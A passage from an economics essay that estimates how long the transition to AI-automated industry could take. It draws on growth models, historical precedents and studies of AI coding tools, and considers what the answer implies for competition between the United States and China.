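| 30%, fourfold output | 6.6 years | 8.5 years | over 10 years |

Binder bases his estimate of four to five years on an average lag of 0.3 to 0.5 years, which he considers realistic for a robot economy. Builders buy materials gradually, so the average lag is about half the construction time, and a half-year lag means projects take about a year. Most factories take one to two years to build and the fastest large ones take about six months, so a year is quick but realistic for a factory. American power plants take much longer. Knowledge Problem's *Booming AI Demand Collides With the Grid* gives a figure of seven to ten years or more for high-voltage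 transmission lines, including permits and lawsuits.

At a 50 percent savings rate, lengthening the lag from half a year to a year adds 1.5 years to the first doubling. If that trend continued, the first doubling would take about nine years with a two-year lag, which corresponds to projects that take four years. This is probably too pessimistic, because a four-year wait for a gas plant includes time in the queue for turbines, and the model already accounts for machinery shortages. But the four-to-five-year estimate also assumes that plants run around the clock. Dropping that assumption adds 1.9 years to the first doubling, before any construction lag is included.

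Saving 50 percent would also be a big change for the United States, where private investment is about 18 percent of GDP. Most of the output would be more factories, so households wouldn't have to buy it all, which answers one of Binder's readers who asked "who is buying a car every other day?" The factories' owners would still need a reason to keep building, and high returns are one. In the standard model of household saving, a country with these growth prospects invests roughly 1/η of its GDP, where η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value to people. The average estimate of η in a survey of more than 200 economists was 1.35, which implies investing about 74 percent. But people formed those preferences when returns were low, and they might want to spend more now if they expected everyone to be rich in ten years.

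Competition between countries is a stronger reason to save, and Binder expects it to push savings rates very high. Raising the rate above about 70 percent doesn't speed up growth further, because machinery makers and builders are already expanding as fast as they can. Even at a savings rate of 20 percent, energy output doubles in under six years if there is no construction lag.

### Where the estimate may be too fast or too slow

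Binder starts counting on a day when AI and robots can already do every job. The transition starts earlier, when AI can do nearly all cognitive work, so its length also includes the time needed to teach robots manual skills. If that took three years and nobody prepared in the meantime, a four-to-five-year doubling would become a seven-to-eight-year transition. Binder calls a few years of diffusion "a rounding error" next to the uncertainty about whether such AI will arrive in 2030 or 2050. That is reasonable for predicting the date of the first doubling, but a few years could nearly double the length of the transition.

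Preparation could save some of this time. The model starts with today's economy, but companies will probably have built many more chip plants, data centers and robot factories by the time AI can do all cognitive work. They could also use AI-directed human workers to expand machine-tool production while robots are still learning. If robots never learned a few of the jobs, displaced workers could do them, as Binder argues.

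The estimate is also too fast because it assumes a planner who knows years in advance which sectors will be short and never builds the wrong factory. Real firms respond to orders and prices, and they worry that the boom might end. GE Vernova has several years of orders but plans to raise turbine output by about 11 percent a year, while machinery production in the model doubles within months. A government could take on the risk of idle factories by guaranteeing purchases, as governments do in wartime, so the planner approximates an economy preparing for war better than an ordinary one.

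Frozen technology makes the estimate too slow. In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder lets industry choose methods that suit cheap robot labor but still uses only technology that exists today or existed in the past. He considers several changes:

- Firms no longer need offices, payroll departments or vehicles with driver's cabs. This is the change he is most confident about.
- Average plants catch up with some of the best plants' advantages. He assumes a much smaller gain than Forethought's threefold improvement, because about two thirds of the measured gap comes from things like pricing, location and errors in the data.
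- Firms buy cheaper equipment that wears out sooner. If the economy doubles every year, a machine's output thirty years from now is worth almost nothing compared with what the same materials could produce today.
- Firms use more labor and less machinery, as they did in 1947. Since then, American industry has replaced workers with machines, and its maximum growth rate with free labor has more than halved.

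He estimates that these changes would raise the maximum growth rate to between 1 and 2 a year, which means doubling every four to eight months. One of his middle estimates, which combines all four changes with short construction lags, is 1.28 a year, compared with 0.68 without the changes. In the first-doubling formula, that increase shortens the wait from 4.1 years to 2.7. Inventions by AI researchers could shorten it further.

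Construction lags reduce the growth gained from more productive machines. With a single kind of capital and no lag, doubling the output of each machine raises the growth rate from 1 to 2. With a half-year lag, it raises the rate only from 0.70 to 1.13, because waiting for buildings slows an economy more when it could otherwise grow faster.

The model probably understates shortages of specialized inputs. It has only 71 sectors and puts all machinery in one, so it counts a factory that makes farm tractors as capacity for making gas turbines. A real tractor factory would need different tools, designs and suppliers before it could make turbines. For the third part, Binder collected construction times for individual sectors but left out order backlogs for turbines and transformers, since a backlog reflects the length of the queue rather than the time needed to build the equipment. That is correct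 in principle, because a queue reflects a shortage of factories and the model should treat it as one. But a model with such broad sectors can miss the shortage entirely.

Advanced chips may be the most important case. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion* suspected that chips would be the main bottleneck because of their long lead times and very complex production, but that growth could still be fairly rapid. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the capital an automated economy needs, and that producers can make up for long lead times by building more capacity. He added that he hadn't looked at chips in detail, and that his model might miss a bottleneck within a larger sector. Chips' small share of spending is weak evidence, since an input can hold back production however little it used to cost. Another reader suggested that chip makers could expand production of older, simpler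 chips much faster than production of the most advanced ones. This would help with motors and sensors but less with the AI that controls them.

The central case also assumes that an AI worker needs about as much computing as a human brain. The plausible range for the brain estimate it uses spans four orders of magnitude. Binder accepts that growth could be considerably slower if AI needed a thousand times as much computing, but he expects the requirement to fall quickly.

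Holding foreign trade fixed has the opposite effect, at least for a single country. The United States could import machine tools from Japan or Germany in the first year instead of waiting to build its own. That would not work if every country wanted machine tools at once, or if the main supplier were a rival.

Finally, the model doesn't account for people refusing to allow new industry. The short lags in the third part leave out all regulatory time, but permits and lawsuits can take years on American power projects. Binder's argument that some country would always allow automated industry may hold for the world as a whole, but it gives no reason to expect fast approvals in any particular country. Residents could also refuse later, when they saw how much land, water and power the second and third doublings would take.

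Most of these problems make the four-to-five-year estimate too short. The main one that makes it too long is the assumption that technology stays fixed. These errors may not cancel out, because better methods raise the growth rate every year, while delays in robotics, investment and permits fall mainly before the first doubling. A slow start followed by very fast growth therefore seems more likely than steady growth at Binder's average pace.

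Critics have also questioned how much the model can show. Fin Moorhouse interviewed Binder for *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), and a person who reposted the interview on the Effective Altruism Forum wrote that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but "say very little about its likelihood". Epoch AI's *Explosive Growth from AI* finds that economic growth models in general provide strong evidence for faster growth once AI replaces labor, but cautions that bottlenecks besides labor may also shape today's growth rate.

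In *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder writes that economists who expect slow growth are implicitly predicting that full automation won't happen, and that they may be right. But an economist could expect full automation and still predict slow growth because investors would be cautious, households would want to consume more, or governments would refuse permits. Binder's model tests a range of values for savings, but assumes away investor caution and permit refusals. It is good evidence against the claim that materials or construction times make fast growth physically impossible.

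The sector model also implies that machinery and metals would double within months, long before energy output did, which would be an early sign that such growth has begun. For comparison, the most recent doubling of the world's robots took six years, according to Forethought.

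## How quickly bottlenecks have been removed so far

American factories took about forty years to get most of the benefit of electricity. During the Second World War, American tank production grew more than fourfold in a year. These precedents suggest very different lengths for the transition to automated industry.

### Forty years to electrify factories

Edison and Swan introduced the light bulb in 1879, and New York and London had central generating stations by 1881. Yet according to the economic historian Paul David (1990), electric motors provided only about 5 percent of the power that drove factory machinery around 1900. They took roughly two more decades to reach half. Manufacturing productivity began to grow much faster only after the First World War.

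The old factories were part of the reason. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned every machine through shafts and belts. History News Network, retelling David's argument, describes factories with many floors stacked around the engine and belts that all ran at the same speed. At first, many owners just replaced the steam engine with a big electric motor. The larger gains came when each machine got its own motor, a change that *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) traces from 1880 to 1930. Separate motors saved energy and, more importantly, let factories get more output from the same workers and equipment. Owners could arrange machines in the order of the work, often on a single floor, and stop one machine without stopping the rest.

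An owner often had to rebuild a factory that still worked to get those gains. If factories last 40 years and owners change the layout only when replacing them, only half would have the new layout after 20 years, even if every owner had known the best design from the first day. AI labor could have worked out the design and trained the engineers much sooner, but it would not have made the old buildings wear out faster.

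Old factories can slow the spread of a new method for decades in an economy that grows by 2 percent a year, but they matter much less when industry grows quickly. If an automated economy doubled its number of factories every year, half of them would be less than a year old, and after three years seven out of eight would have been built within those three years.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case for decades

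Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity in the second sentence of their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*. They divide the path from a new AI method to its economic effects into four stages, each with its own speed limit:

1. Researchers invent a method, which gives AI a new capability.
2. Companies turn the capability into a product. In slides for a 2025 World Bank conference, Narayanan argues that AI can no longer improve just by learning from the internet and now has to learn by doing. Developers therefore need people to use their products before they can improve them, which is one reason self-driving cars took decades.
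3. People start to use the product and learn what it is good for. Narayanan's slides report that 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of work hours. That would raise labor productivity by less than 1 percent.
4. Organizations, laws and norms change to suit the technology. Many people have to agree to these changes, so they can take a very long time. Air traffic control still uses technology from the middle of the twentieth century, though everyone can see the cost.

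In September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied to critics of their paper "AI as Normal Technology" in their newsletter of the same name. They wrote that people often confuse deployment with diffusion. A company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but that doesn't mean they will use it. Almost a year after OpenAI released its first "thinking" models, which reason at length before they answer, less than 1 percent of ChatGPT users used one on any given day. About 12 percent of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis in 2024, up from 11 percent in 2023.

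Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI's effects to come slowly even if its capabilities keep improving rapidly. They think AI that improved its own design would not speed up these effects much, because the main obstacles lie outside the AI. They also find that AI tends to speed up parts of a job that earlier technology had already made fast, while regulation or something else holds up the rest. But they admit in a footnote that they are more likely to be wrong if AI becomes able to improve itself.

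The example of the thinking models also shows how a third-stage obstacle can disappear. With GPT-5, OpenAI made ChatGPT choose between models automatically, and use of the thinking models rose dramatically without users having to learn anything. OpenAI also sends engineers to customers such as the tractor maker John Deere to help fit AI into their work. Few firms can get such help today, but abundant AI labor could provide it to almost all.

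Most of the evidence for the third stage is about how quickly people learn to use AI as a tool. The transition begins later, when AI already does nearly all cognitive work and fewer people would need to learn to use it. *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response, notes that Narayanan and Kapoor exclude "superintelligent" AI from their discussion of how people and AI would divide work, because they consider the usual idea of it incoherent. The fourth stage is harder to dismiss, because a legislature would still have to pass a new law even if a team of AI lawyers could draft it in an afternoon.

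New methods also have to spread from one firm to another. *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth*, an essay from the Economic Innovation Group (EIG), an American think tank, argues that slow spread may limit growth more than a shortage of ideas does. The share of inventors in the US workforce more than quadrupled between 1980 and 2020, but productivity growth was weak. The usual explanation, which Jones and Tonetti build into their model, is that ideas are getting harder to find. But EIG cites research by Fort and colleagues, who found in four decades of data on American firms that firms get at least as many ideas per research dollar as before, and that ideas still help firms grow about as much. Something common to all firms is holding growth down. One candidate is that ideas now spread more slowly from the best firms to the rest.

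If that is right, a million AI researchers at the leading firms would do less for the economy than a million AI engineers helping other firms catch up. A reader of the essay replied that one AI system can pass everything it has learned to another in seconds. That would be a big advantage within a company, but a leading company has little reason to share its AI's knowledge with competitors.

### What wartime production shows

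To estimate robot production, Denain and Rivière collected cases in which a war suddenly raised demand for a complicated product. The table shows the factor by which production grew each year before and after the surge, and the doubling time that the faster rate implies.

| Product | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Doubling time after |
|---|---|---|---|
| US fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times | 8 months |
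| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times | 6 months |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32 times | 1.91 times | 13 months |
| US synthetic rubber, Second World War | about 1 | 4.65 times | 5 months |
| World production of small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times | 30 months |
| US and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | about 1 | 1.7 times | 16 months |

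In the Second World War, governments redirected whole economies, and car makers converted their factories to build military vehicles without having to worry about finding buyers. That worry would have been justified, because production fell sharply as soon as the orders stopped. GE Vernova's caution about building more turbine capacity shows how much the same worry matters in peacetime.

No large industry could be converted to make synthetic rubber, so the United States had to build one from almost nothing. This took four years, despite wartime urgency and huge government funding. Synthetic rubber has the fastest growth rate in the table, but an industry that grows 4.65-fold every year still needs three years to become a hundred times larger. It also needs new plants and people who know how to run them.

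Artillery shell production grew more slowly, in countries that were supplying a war without reorganizing their economies for it. Some products don't need factories at first. Makers of small drones, for example, started in workshops and reached more than 2 million a year. The table's growth rate for drones is low partly because it covers the whole world, including places where the war made little difference.

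The American economy as a whole grew much more slowly than tank or aircraft production. According to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, US output grew by about 18 percent a year from 1941 to 1943, fast enough to double in just over four years. Growth then fell to 8 percent in 1944. Much of the earlier growth came from putting idle people to work, and unemployment fell from around 15 percent in 1940 to about 1 percent by 1944.

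### What happens when AI writes the code

Software is the best place to look for bottlenecks today, because AI already does much of the work and producing software doesn't require building factories. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, and compared how the output of the two changed.

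The study compared three generations of coding tools. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, interactive agents write and edit code alongside the developer, and autonomous agents work on a task alone. The table shows the increase in output 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. A commit is a saved set of changes, and a pull request is a request for other developers to review and accept changes. A repository holds a project's code, and a release is a version packaged for users.

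| Output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Autonomous agents | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | 741% | 658% | 1,630% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% | 290% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% | 180% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% | 150% |
| Repositories worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% | 50% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | not measured | 30% |

The last column adds up results from different groups of developers, so Demirer and colleagues did not observe the 180 percent gain in any one group. Developers also tend to adopt a new tool when they are about to be busy. To check whether this explains the gains, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on Docker, a popular tool without AI, and found a lasting increase in commits of only 23 percent.

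The gains shrink at each step because people still have to do part of the work. From the autocomplete results, Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between what one step produces and the human effort in the next, close to the 0.3 that Jones and Tonetti use for the whole economy. If one step produces x times as much and human effort stays the same, the output of the next step grows by a factor of

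(0.75x^(−3) + 0.25)^(−1/3)

With unlimited code, this formula gives 59 percent more changed files, but after four more steps the gain shrinks to about 9 percent more releases. So if AI could only write code, making it infinitely good at that would add almost nothing to the 10 percent gain that autocomplete already achieved.

Interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, about twice this limit. They could exceed it because they also help with later steps, such as testing a change and preparing it for review. Autonomous agents increased pull requests more than commits, another sign that AI is taking over later steps. But the gain in releases came mainly from users of Anthropic's Claude Code, whose releases rose 29 percent. Users of OpenAI's Codex and GitHub's interactive agent saw almost no increase. Claude Code may have attracted more skilled developers, so the difference might not be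 due to the tool.

Even when developers finish software, people may not use it. Developers released 30,000 to 50,000 new iPhone apps a month in 2023 and 2024, and about 100,000 in April 2026. Yet total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise in any of the app stores that Demirer and colleagues studied. The share of new iPhone apps that got fewer than ten ratings in that time rose from 79 to 86 percent. Either the extra apps are worse, which AI could fix, or people have no more time to discover and try them, which AI can't change.

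### One company's review bottleneck

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a software company told its engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within a year. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The study compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with that of colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. The company did not limit spending on AI tools, so the results are probably better than most firms would get.

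The company reached its target after ten months. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21 to 44 a month, though He and colleagues attribute only about a 1.5-fold increase to AI in their main estimate. Developers' output rose by about 12 percent when they adopted AI and then kept growing. Gains averaged 44 percent in newer projects and 12 percent in those from before 2022. As with steam-powered factories, the benefit was harder to get where the old design was still in use.

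Review soon became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers. Within months, AI was reviewing more of the changes than people were:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Any review by a person | 89% | 68% |
| Written comments from a person | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

This looks like a good example of a limiting step being quickly automated in turn. But some of the speed came from checking less. Because the total tripled, the number of changes that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. Reviewers wrote comments about as often as before and approved many more changes without commenting. The share of changes that developers later had to undo did not rise, which is encouraging, but He and colleagues point out that this measure misses outages and code that gradually becomes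 harder to maintain.

Human review is also limited elsewhere. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found that 61 percent of pull requests by AI agents in popular GitHub projects had no recorded review, and that AI wrote 72 percent of the review comments. People may have looked at some of the changes without commenting. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that human review in open-source AI research projects tends to fall as signs of automation increase. In most of its data, people reviewed a smaller share of AI-written changes than of other changes, but this gap disappeared after weighting by contributor.

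A software company can accept less checking because it can usually undo a bad change in minutes. Owners and regulators would be slower to let AI approve work such as wiring a substation, where a mistake could start a fire and the damage couldn't be undone. The software evidence is therefore more useful for predicting how quickly AI could take over planning and design reviews than when people would trust it with a reactor.

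The two software studies give different explanations for why gains grow over time, which matters for Narayanan and Kapoor's third stage. He and colleagues link the growth to developers' accumulated use of AI, though they can't separate this from better models. Demirer and colleagues looked only at people who adopted Claude Code in its first three weeks. The gain in commits fell and then held steady for months, before rising sharply when Anthropic released a better model, Claude Opus 4.5. Gains can arrive as quickly as new models do if better models are the main cause, but each new group of users has to spend months learning if the main cause is experience. Demirer and colleagues' test is more direct, but it covers one tool and unusually keen users.

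### Which precedents fit AI labor

AI is spreading faster than electric motors did. Claude Code, which Anthropic released in early 2025, wrote or signed more than 5 percent of all public commits on GitHub a year later. Electric motors took nearly twenty years after the first generating stations to provide 5 percent of factory power. But programmers are probably the easiest group to reach. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports that 81 percent of 1,260 social scientists surveyed had tried chatbots for research, but only 20 percent had adopted coding agents. Anthropic sells coding agents and so has an interest in reporting high adoption, but 20 percent is a modest figure.

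Unlike a dynamo, AI labor could redesign the factory around itself. It could plan a new layout, retrain the staff and estimate the savings for every factory at once, which would remove much of the learning that slowed electrification. Owners of working factories could still prefer to wait. They would have more reason to rebuild if competitors with new factories were taking their customers, which could happen within a few years in a fast-growing economy. The forty years that electrification took therefore seem too long an estimate for commercial industry, though some old plants and regulated businesses could easily take that long.

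The wartime cases may be a useful guide even to an economy that needs robots, because former office workers directed by AI could fill the role that human workers filled then, as in the first stage that Forethought describes. Wartime factories often split skilled jobs into simple steps so that people without experience could learn them quickly, and AI could do that too. But many former office workers might refuse factory work or live too far from it. As in 1944, growth would slow once most of the available people had jobs, unless robots were ready by then.

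Of the wartime products, synthetic rubber is probably the closest match for humanoid robots, because both industries had to grow from almost nothing. Robot makers have some advantages, since they already make tens of thousands of robots a year, can convert car plants, and could use AI labor to develop new production methods. But the government paid for the rubber plants before it knew how long the war would last. Robot makers without such a customer may wait for proof that the robots work, which would lengthen the transition.

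## What the length of the transition means for the race between the United States and China

The United States has about seven times as much computing power for AI as China. China has more factories and far more industrial robots, and it refines more of nearly every critical mineral than any other country. Automating industry takes both computing power and industrial capacity, and the length of the transition affects which one gives a country the bigger advantage.

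### More AI workers with equally good models

In RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025), Lennart Heim argued that the United States has an advantage because it has more chips. He expected Chinese models to match American ones that year, but thought the number of copies each country could run mattered more. He compared chips to production lines. A manufacturer with one line can make an excellent product, but it makes fewer units at a higher cost and has less room to try new designs. Similarly, China can gather enough chips to train one very good model but have too few to run it across its economy. If AI systems work like remote employees, the country with more chips has more staff for drug discovery, logistics, robotics and AI research.

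Chinese models have trailed the best American models by 3 to 14 months since 2023, according to *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy*, which the research firm Rhodium Group published in August 2026.

Heim puts the American advantage in computing power at roughly ten to one, though a chart in the same article gives the United States 77 percent and China 12 percent, which is closer to six to one. According to newer figures in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips that China makes itself. The Chinese total is uncertain because of smuggling. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought in computing power equal to 660,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips by the end of 2025, about a third of China's total, but the estimate ranges from 290,000 to 1.6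 million.

The gap looks smaller when measured in years. World AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. At that rate, a country with a seventh of its rival's computing power would reach the rival's current level in about 1.6 years. If both countries' computing power kept growing at that rate, China would stay about 1.6 years behind.

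China may not be able to grow that fast. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the leading Chinese maker of AI chips, will produce less than 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only about 1 percent by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much usable memory as its whole domestic supply in 2028, Epoch AI expects that Huawei would produce only about 11 percent as much computing power as Nvidia. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written for a scenario project, instead assumes that China's share of world AI computing will rise from about 11 percent to 15 percent by 2031. That could happen while Huawei's output stayed small, but only if China got many chips from other makers or from abroad.

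CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* objects that national chip totals are the wrong measure. It projected 14.3 million AI chips in the United States and 4.6 million in China at the end of 2025, but argues that China only has to concentrate enough of its chips in one laboratory to match the best American model. Doing so could give China AI that can do nearly all cognitive work sooner. Heim's argument is about how many AI workers China could then run, which depends on its total number of chips.

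CSIS expects the strategy of concentration to fail eventually, because by 2030 a single leading model may need millions of chips. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a Huawei data center in Inner Mongolia with the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 percent of what the world's largest data center has.

AI workers in industry also need factories to work with. Suppose that China has 100 units of AI labor and 3 units of factories, while the United States has 700 units of AI labor and 1 unit of factories. The formula from the earlier example, with equal weights on the two inputs, gives these results:

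| σ between AI labor and factories | US output compared with China's |
|---|---|
| 0.3 | one third |
| 1 | 1.5 times |
| 2 | 5.5 times |

When AI labor can't replace factories, China produces three times as much, and its shortage of AI workers makes almost no difference. The American advantage appears only when σ is higher, and σ takes time to rise because firms have to find substitutes and redesign their products. The advantage Heim describes therefore helps industry least in the first years after AI becomes good enough. The United States will probably still have more AI workers if substitutes arrive quickly, but it may not if they take twenty years.

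Some uses of AI labor need hardly any factories, so a lead in AI helps a country there immediately. Rhodium Group gives the example of Mythos, an Anthropic model that finds unknown security flaws in software. Chinese firms can't fix the flaws it finds until they have a comparable model, so for some months the United States could see weaknesses that China could not. A lead of a few months could matter far more in a cyber conflict than in steelmaking.

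### China's lead in factories, materials and power

China's factories added about $4.7 trillion of value in 2024, roughly 1.6 times as much as American factories, according to World Bank figures. China also installed about 295,000 industrial robots that year, nearly nine times the roughly 34,000 installed in the United States, according to the International Federation of Robotics. The value figures probably understate the physical difference between the two industrial bases, because many goods cost less in China. The robot figures probably overstate it, because they cover one year and one kind of machine. The examples below mostly assume that China's industrial base is three times as large as America's, a rough guess between the two ratios.

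Rhodium Group compares China with the G7+, its name for the G7 countries, the rest of the European Union, and six others including South Korea and Taiwan. It scores eight layers of technology, from raw materials to apps. The G7+ dominates chips, cloud computing and apps. China dominates raw materials and devices, including robots, and leads in energy. So, apart from chips, China is strongest in the layers that an automated factory needs most.

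China is the leading refiner of 19 of 20 critical materials, and Chinese companies make up an estimated 63 percent of the supply chain for humanoid robots. Rhodium cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that replacing every Chinese part would raise the cost of Tesla's Optimus robot from $46,000 to $131,000. In Binder's model of an automated economy, a cost increase of that size would slow growth only moderately. But the estimate holds only if somebody else can supply the parts. The average rare earth mine outside China takes about eight years to develop, so for several years the United States might be unable to buy enough magnets at any price.

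Rhodium estimates that China will also have enough spare electricity in 2030 to run 280 gigawatts of data centers with American chips, more than twice its projection for the United States. Huawei's systems need 2.5 times as much energy for the same computing, so with Chinese chips that electricity would support only as much computing as about 110 gigawatts of data centers with American chips. In that case, electricity would not hold back Chinese AI, but it would not make up for the shortage of chips either.

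Beijing has chosen a strategy that suits these strengths. Its "AI+" plan aims to have AI agents, applications and devices in more than 70 percent of the economy by 2027 and more than 90 percent by 2030. Rhodium calls the targets vague. Meeting them would also take a lot of computing power. Factory robots can run small models on their own chips, but agents that plan long, complicated jobs need data centers.

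Rhodium sees two weaknesses in China's position. China still relies on foreign suppliers for chipmaking equipment, and they have about three quarters of the Chinese market. Chinese firms also need foreign customers, so if a group of countries closed their markets to them, they could be left with factories they can't use. This second weakness would matter less in an industrial explosion, since most of the output would go into building more factories at home.

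### How long a lead has to be

Suppose the leader's automated industry starts growing L years before its rival's, and that both double every D years once they start. While the rival waits, the leader's output grows by a factor of

2^(L/D)

After that both grow at the same rate, so the ratio between them stays where it is. If the rival's industrial base was b times larger to begin with, the leader ends up ahead only if

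L > D × log₂(b)

| Rival's industrial base (b) | Lead needed if output doubles every 6 months | Every year | Every 4 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.6 times larger (manufacturing value) | 0.3 years | 0.7 years | 2.7 years |
| 3 times larger | 0.8 years | 1.6 years | 6.3 years |
| 9 times larger (new robots) | 1.6 years | 3.2 years | 12.7 years |

Binder's estimate of about one doubling a year corresponds to the middle column. At that speed, the leader's output would grow to 2.2 times its starting level in 14 months, the length of the longest recent lead in AI models. That would be enough to overtake a rival 1.6 times its initial size, but not one three times as large. If output took four years to double, it would grow only 22 percent in 14 months.

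The formula leaves out four things:

- Trade lets a country use foreign factories and foreign AI, which makes both b and L hard to define.
- Copying shortens the rival's wait, because it can learn from what the leader has already built.
- Conflict could destroy factories or cut off supplies before either country has finished growing.
- Growth rates may rise with the size of the economy, so an early lead could keep widening.

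The assumption of a constant doubling time also matters. In most of the estimates, the first doubling takes several years and later ones take about a year. If the rival has to go through the same slow start, a two-year lead amounts to a factor of 1.4 in output while output doubles every four years, and a factor of 4 once both economies double every year. The leader would then benefit from waiting. But a country with more factories, robots and power plants could get through the slow start faster.

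### Three transitions and two leads

Suppose the American transition takes 3, 10 or 30 years, and the United States gets AI capable of nearly all cognitive work either 2 or 5 years before China. Both leads are longer than the present gap between American and Chinese models. Suppose also that the transition takes 40 percent less time in China. That figure is a guess, but China builds factories much faster than most Western countries and has a better supply of parts and electricity. Other steps, such as teaching robots new skills, would probably take about as long in both countries.

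| US transition | US lead in AI | US output when China gets the same AI, compared with its starting level | Which country doubles its own output first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 years | 2 years | 1.6 times | United States, by 0.8 years |
| 3 years | 5 years | 8 times | United States, by 3.8 years |
| 10 years | 2 years | 1.15 times | China, by 2 years |
| 10 years | 5 years | 1.4 times | United States, by 1 year |
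| 30 years | 2 years | 1.05 times | China, by 10 years |
| 30 years | 5 years | 1.12 times | China, by 7 years |

The third column assumes steady growth during the transition and a doubling every year after it. Actual growth would probably start more slowly, so the smaller gains in that column are likely overestimates.

The United States gains most from leading in AI if the transition takes 3 years and its lead lasts 5. Its output would then double three times before China could start, which would put it well ahead even if China began with three times as much industry. From the same starting point, a United States with a 2-year lead would double its output first but still produce less than China.

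The country with the factories and materials gains most when the transition takes about 10 years and the American lead in AI is short. In that case, China gets equally good AI when American output has risen by only 15 percent, and its larger industrial base then lets it build faster. The Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen* warns of this outcome. Chen, a researcher at Harvard, argues that the best language models don't automatically lead to AI in the physical economy, because a country also needs investors, suppliers, and manufacturers willing to put robots on the factory floor. He points out that Tesla has perhaps the most advanced self-driving system, yet needed years of factory work to mass-produce competitive electric cars.

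If the transition takes 30 years, the American lead in AI would end before it had much effect on physical output. A 5-year lead would add 12 percent to that output. Over that time, education, investment, politics and the size of the workforce would probably matter more than which country had the better AI at the start.

The results depend heavily on how much faster China builds. If it builds 40 percent faster, the United States finishes first only if its lead is longer than 40 percent of its own transition, which means 1.2, 4 or 12 years for transitions of 3, 10 or 30 years. If China built only 20 percent faster, a lead half as long would be enough. If AI labor sped up American construction more than Chinese construction, because planning and permits cause more of the delay in the United States, the difference in building speed might shrink further.

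China could also lengthen the American transition deliberately. In October 2025 it announced that companies anywhere in the world would need its permission to trade magnets containing even tiny amounts of certain Chinese rare earths, but later postponed the rule for a year as part of a trade truce. A real cutoff could delay American robots by more than either lead in the table, unless substitutes such as iron-nitrogen magnets were ready by then.

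### Whether one country could outgrow the rest

In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson discusses a much more extreme outcome, in which one country eventually produces more than 99 percent of the world's output without attacking anyone. He calls the ideas speculative and considers his conclusions tentative.

His argument starts from growth that speeds up as an economy gets larger, because an automated economy can turn extra output into extra workers. If the growth rate is proportional to output, then output follows

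Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is the starting output and k is a constant. Take two countries that don't trade, one producing 2 units a year and growing at 10 percent, the other producing 1 unit and growing at 5 percent. After five years they produce 4 and 1.3 units. After nine years they produce 20 and 1.8. The larger country started with twice as much and now has eleven times as much. With ordinary growth at equal rates, it would still have twice as much.

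This argument doesn't clearly favor either country. Davidson measures size by GDP, and the United States has the largest, about a quarter of the world total. But the feedback works through machines that make more machines, and a large part of American GDP is things like rent and health care, which don't contribute to that feedback. If manufacturing is the better measure, China starts ahead. Davidson thinks that China could pass half of world output if it led in AI.

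Davidson first considers the objection that trade would stop the United States from outgrowing the rest of the world. If the other countries trade with one another, they grow as a single bloc with three quarters of world output, and the United States can't outgrow them. A country or bloc therefore needs more than half of world output before it can outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States might reach that share. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

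No country makes everything it needs. American chip production depends on ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade might cut every country's output to a third. He argues that a country could accept this if growth were fast enough to make up the loss. Recovering from a threefold fall takes 1.6 doublings, which would be 1.6 years if output doubled every year, but more than six years if it doubled every four. Few governments would survive six years of such reduced output.

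Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection to the idea that the leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. Other countries can copy technology that the leader has to invent, which is how Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model, with a graph showing that longer thinking improved the results, helped others build similar systems. A rival can also buy a robot and take it apart. To prevent this, a government would have to stop its own companies from selling their best products abroad, which would cost them a lot of money. Davidson concludes that the leading country could probably still outgrow the world, but only with a large and well-coordinated effort to block copying. He thinks this effort would most likely come from a bloc of the United States and its allies that extends today's chip controls.

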